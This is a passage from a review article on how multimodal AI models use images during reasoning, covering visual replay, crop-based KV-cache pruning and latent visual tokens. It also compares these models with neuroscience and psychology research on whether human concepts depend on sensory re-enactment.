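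Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55 per cent were mistakes about what the image showed, 33 per cent were mistakes in logic, and the rest were mistakes in knowledge. For most of the mistakes about the image, the model had given the right answer at one or more earlier interruptions. Tian and colleagues take this to suggest that further reasoning misled the model, but they call the measure loose because a single correct answer at any interruption counts. A model that guessed independently among four options at ten interruptions would be right at least once 94 per cent of the time.

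They attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", in which a model attends less and less to the image as its text grows. To test this, they interrupted the reasoning at four points and inserted either the whole image again (visual replay) or a sentence such as "I have to look back" (a focus prompt). The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Focus prompt | Visual replay |
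|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The focus prompt adds no visual information, so its gain of 0.6 points can come only from better use of what the model already has. Replay cannot restore lost detail either, because the encoder produces the same vectors from the same picture at the same resolution. But the repeated image tokens come after the question and the reasoning, so the language model can use both when it processes the image again. These results support the idea that models fail to use details they still have, though the small gains suggest that this explains only a small share of the errors.

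Training can reduce this neglect of the image. Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 write true and false statements about each training image, and asked the model being trained to judge them at 20 points in its reasoning. Correct judgments earned a reward, which counted about 4.5 times as much at the end of the reasoning as at the beginning. The trained model averaged 51.1 per cent across six sets of mathematical questions, against 49.1 for Vision-R1, and 63.1 across four general sets, against 59.9. Its attention to the image still declined, but more slowly. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports the same partial effect from a different training method.

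A fall in the image's share of attention is not in itself evidence of neglect, because *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows. If 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens all match a query equally well, the image gets 83 per cent of the attention. After 900 more text tokens that match equally well, it gets 33 per cent, although the match with each image token has not changed. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) offers another explanation, that prompts such as "think step by step" spread attention across irrelevant parts of the image. In that case the problem is where in the image the model looks, and giving the image a higher total share of attention would not solve it.

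A benefit from visual replay would be consistent with the finding of Sammani and Deligiannis that removing the image late in an answer often has little effect on performance. Removal tests whether the model is using the image at that stage, while replay tests whether it would benefit from using it more. A model that has stopped using the image would be unaffected by its removal but could still benefit from seeing it again.

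A model can write about looking at an image again without doing so. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) removed critical visual information from mathematical questions. Reasoning models then wrote more about checking the image and their own logic, but seldom declined to answer.

### What a new crop can replace

In *CanopyKV*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that can do up to 32 rounds of cropping, still needs from earlier views once it has a new one. For 320 samples from five sets of fine-detail questions, they deleted part of the stored keys and values for an earlier view, supplied a new crop and asked about a fact that the deleted part had shown.

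Deletion lowered accuracy by 1.56 percentage points when the fact lay inside the area of the new crop, but deleting an equal amount lowered it by 24.84 points when the fact lay outside. A new crop can therefore replace almost all the old evidence for its own area, but the model still depends on the earlier view for everything else. The vectors at the text positions did not make up for the loss, so in this setting the model had not moved all the relevant visual information into them.

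Yang and colleagues also found that stored image tokens remain useful for a long time. In artificial scenes, they kept a selection of tokens from an early view while the model examined other parts of the picture. After eight such steps, the model answered 90.8 per cent of questions about the early view correctly. When they instead drew a new random selection from the stored tokens at each step, only six of the original 296 tokens remained and accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent. The model could still read old image tokens when a question required them, which suggests that what Tian and colleagues call forgetting is a failure to use the tokens rather than a loss of their contents.

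However, a model can do better when it discards part of what it has stored from earlier views. Yang and colleagues developed a method that keeps about a quarter of the stored keys and values, favouring areas that later crops do not cover. With it, Mini-o3 improved from 82.2 to 85.3 per cent on V-Star, from 67.4 to 71.1 on HR-Bench 8K and from 43.0 to 53.5 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where it also needed six rounds per question instead of ten. The improvement depended on what the method kept. On VisualProbe, accuracy rose from 51.3 to 55.5 per cent with the full method, but fell to 47.0 without the preference for uncovered areas.

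### Imagining with hidden vectors

A model could imagine what it needs instead of encoding more pixels, much as some theories of human concepts describe thinking as simulation. In latent visual reasoning, the model produces a marker that switches it out of writing text. For a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12, it feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. A second marker then returns it to text. These hidden vectors, called latent tokens, are meant to represent an intermediate picture, such as a close-up or a rotated shape.

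Most of these models learn from examples with a helper image. The loss is

L = L_text + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ d(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting words, ẑₖ is the k-th of K vectors that the model generates, zₖ is the corresponding target computed from the helper image, and d measures the distance between them. The constant γ sets how much this match counts.

The model computes its latent tokens from vectors it already has, so they cannot add information about the image, but they could still help by putting existing information into a more useful form. The 32 vectors in ReMAP can add information because they come from newly encoded pixels.

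In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether latent tokens contribute to a model's answer. They used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step. If the latent tokens are that step, changing the input should change the tokens, and changing the tokens should change the answer.

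Neither link was strong. In the models Monet, LVR and Mirage, latent tokens were very similar across images and tasks, and became more so with each step. When Li and colleagues replaced all of Monet's latent tokens with a single fixed vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V-Star and fell by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K. They also wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that the latent tokens should have represented. Monet answered 76.7 per cent of these correctly when given the image, but with only the latent tokens as input it did worse than a model that guessed from the question text.

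Li and colleagues replaced the helper images in Monet's training data with written descriptions. The resulting model, CapImagine, scored 85.9 per cent on V-Star and 70.7 on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 83.3 and 68.0 for Monet. When they altered its descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, its accuracy on V-Star fell to 22.5 per cent. This shows that the answer depends on the text. However, the comparison with latent tokens is uneven, because a misleading description is a stronger intervention than an uninformative vector.

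The descriptions also explain only part of CapImagine's success. Li and colleagues had removed most of the training examples for poor quality. A model trained on the remaining examples, with a single marker in place of each description, scored 82.7 per cent on V-Star and matched CapImagine on HR-Bench 4K at 74.1. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.4 and 68.0. DeepEyes, which uses real crops, outscored CapImagine on V-Star and both versions of HR-Bench, so imagining in text did not fully replace new visual input.

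### Why models bypass their latent tokens

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) checked whether the latent tokens in these tests were too poor to use. They gave four models the correct vectors, computed from the helper image, and found no consistent improvement. LVR, for example, scored 73 per cent with its own latent tokens, 77 with the correct ones and 78 when it skipped them.

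Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data doesn't teach models to use the latent tokens. The helper images are mostly crops of the original picture, so a model can find the same information in its image tokens. They tested this by training a model called LanteRn on three kinds of data. The first used ordinary crops. The second covered the relevant region of the original picture, so that only the latent tokens contained it. In the third, the model had to rotate a Tetris-like shape, and the helper image showed the rotation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

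| Latent tokens supplied | Ordinary crops | Covered region | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Random noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |

With ordinary crops, the content of the latent tokens made no difference. In the other two cases, the model clearly used them. But when it had to generate its own latent tokens for the rotated shapes, it scored only 33 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a model trained with meaningless placeholders and 25 per cent for chance.

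Training data is therefore only part of the problem. The model could use a picture of the rotation but could not produce one internally. The vectors it generated were nearly identical to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and resembled the correct vector for a given puzzle no more than chance would predict.

### Training a model to depend on its imagery

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, blame the training objective for letting models ignore their latent tokens. The text loss rewards the right words, and the matching loss rewards latent tokens that resemble the helper image, but neither requires the model to use those tokens to produce its words.

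The AnchorSim method penalizes a model for ignoring its latent tokens. At each reasoning step, it computes the next-word probabilities twice, once normally and once with the latent tokens hidden, and rewards a difference between the two. This reward alone could teach the model to let arbitrary vectors change its answer, so a second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of a teacher, an averaged copy of the model that also receives the correct answer.

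Luo and colleagues compared AnchorSim with the same model before this last stage of training. They altered the first group of latent tokens and let each model continue. The answer changed in 15 to 17 per cent of cases before the AnchorSim stage and in 29 to 37 per cent after it. The alterations lowered the AnchorSim model's accuracy by up to nine points but did not lower the earlier model's. The latent tokens had begun to affect the answers, and their content was at least partly useful.

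Most of AnchorSim's gain in accuracy came before its new objective was applied. Across nine sets of questions, AnchorSim averaged 62.4 per cent, compared with 48.9 for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model had already reached 59.7 before the AnchorSim stage, so the new objective added 2.7 points. Much of the earlier gain came from VSP, a set of planning puzzles, where accuracy rose from 9.3 to 74.8 per cent after training on data from the same source.

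The latent tokens can affect the answer without being pictures. Luo and colleagues define their content only as information that depends on the image and bears on the answer, and AnchorSim does not require this information to be decodable into an image.

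## What human brains and text-only models show about sensory content

Latent tokens can affect an answer without being pictures, and human concepts might work similarly. Someone who thinks about a lemon may use only an abstract code that sight and language share, or may also reactivate some of the brain activity that seeing a lemon produces. Brain recordings provide good evidence for a shared code. Researchers have investigated whether that code is enough by studying patients who lose their concepts, people who have never seen colour, and language models that learned only from text.

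### Concept cells and semantic dementia

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known evidence from single neurons in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). Eight patients with epilepsy had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name. Of the 132 neurons or small groups of neurons that responded to any picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. These stimuli were all visual, but in 2009 the group also found neurons that responded to spoken names.

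These concept cells show that very different inputs can activate the same neuron. The cells probably do not store the concept itself, because people with severe damage to the hippocampus usually still know what a dog or a hammer is, even though they have great difficulty forming new memories.

In semantic dementia, by contrast, patients gradually lose this knowledge as both anterior temporal lobes deteriorate. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) describes how a patient may be unable to name an orange and may also not know to peel it before eating it. If concepts consisted only of separate visual, verbal and motor knowledge, damage to one region should not affect all three. This pattern is the main evidence for the hub that the hub-and-spoke theory places in the anterior temporal lobes. Patients with damage to frontal and posterior temporal regions can instead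 use a concept in one task but not in another, which suggests that they still have the knowledge but cannot reliably select the relevant part.

Semantic dementia shows that people need the hub, but not that the hub is sufficient. Patients lack the concept even though their sensory regions are largely intact, which counts against theories in which sensory records alone are enough. To test whether the hub alone is enough, researchers would need the opposite case, an intact hub without its sensory regions.

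The hub may also respond more to some kinds of concept than to others. In *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub*, Muraki, Pexman and Binney (2025) used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, with settings that improve the normally poor signal from this region. Twenty-eight people decided whether words were verbs and, as a comparison task, whether numbers were odd or even. The centre of the proposed hub responded to verbs for bodily actions, emotions and events (such as "dissolve"), but not to verbs for mental states.

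### Decoding pictures and captions from the same brain

In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) looked for shared representations across the whole brain. Six people each viewed more than 8,000 photographs and captions in random order, and pressed a button when one matched the item just before it. A caption that followed a photograph matched if it described the photograph correctly.

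The researchers then trained decoders. A decoder takes the pattern of brain activity b and predicts the vector that an artificial network produces for the same scene:

ẑ = W·b

Each comparison involves two scenes, and the prediction counts as correct if it is more similar to the right scene's vector than to the other's, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Some decoders learned from brain activity recorded while people saw photographs, some from activity recorded while they saw captions, and some, called modality-agnostic in the study, from both. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

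| Decoder trained on | Photographs and captions | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Captions | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Both | 81.9 | 72.5 |

Nikolaus and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of the modality-agnostic decoders to their having more training data. These decoders could also have learned separate rules for photographs and captions, so testing decoders on the kind of input they were not trained on gives better evidence for a shared code. Decoders trained on captions identified photographs with 73.3 per cent accuracy, and those trained on photographs identified captions with 68.0 per cent.

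To locate the shared patterns, the researchers repeated the analysis on small patches of cortex with a radius of about 9 millimetres. A patch qualified only if a modality-agnostic decoder worked for both kinds of input and decoders trained on either kind also worked on the other. Qualifying patches were widespread, especially in the left hemisphere, and the strongest were near the border of the temporal and parietal lobes. The anterior temporal lobes were not among the strongest regions. That seems to contradict the hub-and-spoke theory, but the scan did not use the settings that improve the signal in those lobes.

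A shared pattern does not show that the brain can do without its sensory areas. A caption might partly recreate the visual activity that a photograph of the scene would cause, as in Barsalou's example of the word "dog". The task encouraged this, since picturing each caption makes it easier to compare with the next photograph. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether the shared patterns represent abstract concepts or simpler features that pictures and captions have in common. When they asked participants to imagine a scene, they could decode the scene from many of the same regions and from parts of the early visual cortex. This shows that visual areas can take part in thought, at least when people are told to imagine something.

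For *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures* (2024), Bezsudnova, Quinn and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic fields while 31 people saw 48 objects as pictures and as written words. They trained classifiers on the recordings to distinguish big things from small ones, and moving things from still ones. Classifiers trained on words began to work for pictures about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and those trained on pictures began to work for words about 225 milliseconds after the word appeared.

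This is probably too fast for people to form a mental picture on purpose, but visual areas could still activate quickly and automatically. Participants also had a reason to translate, because occasional test questions used pictures during the word blocks and words during the picture blocks. Like a probe, a decoder cannot show whether the brain uses the information it finds.

### Simulating different kinds of hub

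Researchers can build artificial networks with and without a hub, which they cannot do with human brains. *Reverse-engineering the cortical architecture for controlled semantic cognition* (2021), by Rebecca Jackson, Timothy Rogers and Matthew Lambon Ralph, compared seven such architectures with the same number of units and connections. Each had three artificial senses, and each concept had features in all three.

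In each task, a network received a concept's features in one sense and a signal indicating which sense to answer in. Three input senses and three output senses made nine tasks. After training, the researchers tested whether the network's internal patterns reflected everything the concepts had in common, not only the features relevant to the current task. In the earlier example, such a network would group a pear with other fruit rather than with a light bulb.

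The best architecture had a single hub that connected all three senses, with an intermediate layer between the senses and the hub. Separate hubs for each pair of senses did worse because none received all the features of a concept. Adding paired hubs to a central one did not help, because the network could then solve many tasks without the central hub, so the central hub learned less.

The best network also had shortcut connections, a small number of direct links in both directions between the sensory layers and the hub. These let some sensory information reach the hub without passing through the intermediate layer. Unlike a residual connection, a shortcut connects individual units through a learned weight. The task signal worked best when it entered through a separate part of the network, so that the hub could represent a concept in the same way whatever the task was.

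*How does our brain help us understand and interact with the world* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) reports that damage to this network caused problems like those that follow stroke or dementia. This is useful support because the researchers had chosen the architecture only for how well it learned concepts.

However, the simulation cannot settle whether sensory re-enactment is part of having a concept. The network had to give every answer by activating features in a sensory layer, so its design made re-enactment necessary. A person can also answer in words or draw a conclusion.

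Jackson and colleagues compare the model with recordings by Tiesinga and others from electrodes in the right temporal lobes of patients with epilepsy. The patients watched short videos. In one task, which the researchers treat as a task about concepts, they judged whether the actor was a man or a woman. In the other, they judged which of two actions the actor performed. During the first task, activity was strongest at the tip of the temporal lobe and weaker in an area just behind it. Signals first travelled from the rear area to the tip, then both areas responded and signals travelled back from the tip. The review likens the rear area to the model's intermediate layer and the tip to its hub, and describes connections that could correspond to the shortcuts.

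The match is encouraging, but it comes from the people who led the two studies. The recordings cover one hemisphere and a single pair of tasks. The method for tracing signals, Granger causality, tests whether earlier activity in one area helps predict later activity in another, so a third area that drives both can produce a false connection.

*Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* (2023) simulates semantic dementia without assigning concepts to a hub in advance. Its model has areas and connections based on the cortex, and learns by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. Conceptual representations emerge from simulated sensory and motor experience. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph tested which wiring is best for learning concepts. The 2023 paper instead starts with wiring and learning rules that neuroscientists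 have already found, and tests what develops from them.

### Behavioural tests of re-enactment

Psychologists have tested for re-enactment by measuring how quickly people respond. In an experiment by Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Lawrence Barsalou (2003), people were quicker to confirm that a blender can be loud after a question about another sound, such as rustling leaves, than after one about a taste. If people check such facts using the relevant sensory system, switching to a different one should take time.

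Rolf Zwaan and colleagues (2002) had people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky or in its nest, and then asked whether a pictured object had been mentioned. After the sentence about the sky, people recognised an eagle faster with its wings spread than with its wings folded. An earlier study by Robert Stanfield and Zwaan (2001) found that people also recognised an object faster when its orientation matched the one the sentence implied, such as upright for a pencil in a cup or flat for one in a drawer. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak (2002) reported that people who answered by moving a hand away from the body were faster when the sentence also described a movement away, such as closing a drawer.

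These findings have not held up equally well. In *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (2012), Zwaan and Pecher repeated the picture experiments online and again found advantages for matching shape and orientation, with a larger effect for shape. They also found an advantage for matching colour, although the original colour experiment had found the opposite. A later study of orientation with nearly 4,000 participants in 18 languages found no convincing advantage. The movement effect fared worst. Eighteen laboratories tested one version of it in a preregistered study co-authored by Glenberg and Kaschak (Morey and colleagues, 2022). None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

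The failures are evidence against the idea that readers automatically re-enact every movement and orientation that a sentence implies. They are weaker evidence against grounded theories in general, since a simulation might include the shape of an eagle but not the angle of a pencil. But the shape effect is only weak evidence that re-enactment is necessary. People who know that a picture will follow each sentence have a reason to imagine one, and grounding by interaction could also explain the effect.

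### What people born blind know about colour

People who are blind from birth provide a more direct test, because they cannot reactivate colours they have never seen. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults understood colour in similar ways but did not always agree on isolated facts about it. John Locke had thought that people born blind could learn such facts but not understand colour.

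Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, because a banana's colour depends on what kind of thing it is and a stop sign's colour has a purpose. The blind participants also made similar judgements to the sighted ones about invented objects and gave similar explanations, so they were not only repeating facts they had heard.

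This shows that people can acquire a rich concept of colour without visual experience of it, but not that sighted people represent colour in the same way. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues, 2020) compared blind and sighted people. A region in the left anterior temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while some other regions did so only in sighted people. Sighted people therefore seem to have two sources for the same knowledge, one of which depends on having seen colours. If so, the amodal and grounded theories are each partly right, and a task that can be solved using either source will not distinguish between the theories.

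### How much sensory knowledge text provides

A language model trained only on text lacks the touch, hearing and body that a blind person still has, so it can show how much about the senses people have put into words. Pavlick argues that if models with and without sensory training represent concepts alike, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those concepts. If they differ, they cannot be equally good models of the mind, and researchers should use data from people to decide between them.

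Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and four models from 2023 rated about 4,442 English words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The ratings covered seven general dimensions, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, and how strongly people associate the word with each of six senses and five parts of the body. For example, a model had to rate how much people experience "flower" by smelling. The first version of the question asked about the model's own experience, and the models replied that they had no body.

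The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using the agreement between pairs of people as the standard. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model fell short of this standard.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

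The sensory and motor comparisons used 105 and 196 pairs of people per dimension, far fewer than the 22,730 used for the general ones. Small samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so this should have favoured the models on the dimensions where they did worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that texts describe movement less often than other properties, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

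They also tested whether learning from images explained the better results of GPT-4 and Gemini. For each dimension, they computed

change = artanh(r₂) − artanh(r₁)

where r₁ is the text-only model's correlation with people's ratings and r₂ is that of the model also trained on images. The function artanh stretches the scale near 1, where improvements are harder to achieve. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation for how easy a word is to imagine rose from 0.26 in GPT-3.5 to 0.91 in GPT-4, a change of about 1.26. For actions of the foot or leg, it rose from 0.38 to 0.58, a change of about 0.26.

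Dimensions that people associate more closely with vision improved more. This association explained 70 per cent of the variation in the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than access to images, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text, so training on images cannot be the only way to reach that level.

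*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Wu, Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, to rate how visual words are, and its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They then trained the model on human ratings for some English words and tested it on others. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, although those ratings covered only the senses, not movement.

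The model had received no new sensory input, only ratings from people who had sensory experience. It may have learned to express knowledge it already had, or it may have learned from the ratings how sensory properties vary across words, which would be a form of second-hand grounding. Training on questions and answers about the same sort of knowledge hardly improved the model's own ratings, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the rating task.

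*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) is a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues. Ciaccio and Rinaldi accept that language alone leaves a model with a poor representation of highly sensory concepts. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains, since a model that does well on text might be using what speakers have seen and felt. They propose adding hearing and smell to models one at a time to see which senses improve predictions of human behaviour. Vision may contribute much more than taste or smell.

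### Knowing about experience and using it

A rating question names the property it asks about, so a model may answer well even if it doesn't use that property in ordinary thought. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared ratings with a more open-ended task. They gave 21 language models abstract words such as "justice" and asked what properties, situations or associations came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. Across 293 words, they correlated how often models and people used each category.

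The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A different set of words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people.

When the researchers instead asked the models to rate words on 14 named dimensions, the best model reached 0.76 and people reached 0.87. The difference between the tasks remained for the 93 words common to both, with models reaching 78 per cent of the human level in rating and 32 per cent in free listing.

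The models could therefore judge how a concept relates to experience but did not draw on that knowledge as people do. Results from sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models supported this. Some features correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings on most of the dimensions, and strengthening such features made the smaller model list more properties of the matching kind.

The models listed emotions and internal states too rarely and relied too heavily on verbal associations. Overall, they listed sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, though for different words, so the gap between models and people is not mainly a lack of sensory content. Models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions were somewhat closer to people, so part of the gap comes from later training rather than from learning through text. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models with access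 to images did not close the gap.

### What a likeness between a model and a brain can show

Some networks keep sensory and conceptual processing apart by design, which makes it possible to compare each part with the brain. In CATS Net, a network from 2026, an image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers x. A concept is a separate list of only 20 numbers, c, from which the network computes a set of gates g(c) between 0 and 1. It then decides whether the picture shows the concept by using

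x ⊙ g(c)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. If x is (4, 2) and the gates are (1, 0), the result is (4, 0), so the concept lets one visual property through and blocks the other. The concept has an effect only by changing how the network processes a picture, which makes it more like a convergence zone than a code that works alone.

The developers compared the network with fMRI scans of 26 people who named pictures of 95 objects. They measured whether objects with similar concept vectors also produced similar activity in the visual cortex, after removing similarities already present in the classifier's output. The average correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary image classifier. Noise in the scans and differences between training runs limited the possible correlation to about 0.25. The result was consistent across 30 trained copies of the network, which makes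 it unlikely to be an accident of one training run but does not show that it would hold for other people.

Even a much higher correlation would be hard to interpret. It could reflect only broad categories, as with separately trained vision and language models, and it would not reveal the format of either representation. For example, Nikolaus and colleagues' decoders predicted vectors from a network trained on several modalities with 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.3 per cent for GPT-2, which learned only from text, and 82.0 per cent for the vision model DINOv2.

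People write captions about the things they notice in pictures, so a text model's vectors for those captions will match much of the brain's response to the pictures. GPT-2's success therefore does not mean that the brain represents photographs in words. A more informative comparison would use two copies of one model, trained on the same text, with only one of them also trained on images. If images matter in the way grounded theories claim, the copy trained on images should better predict activity in the visual areas of people who are reading about colours, and it should lose that advantage when the readers have been blind from birth.
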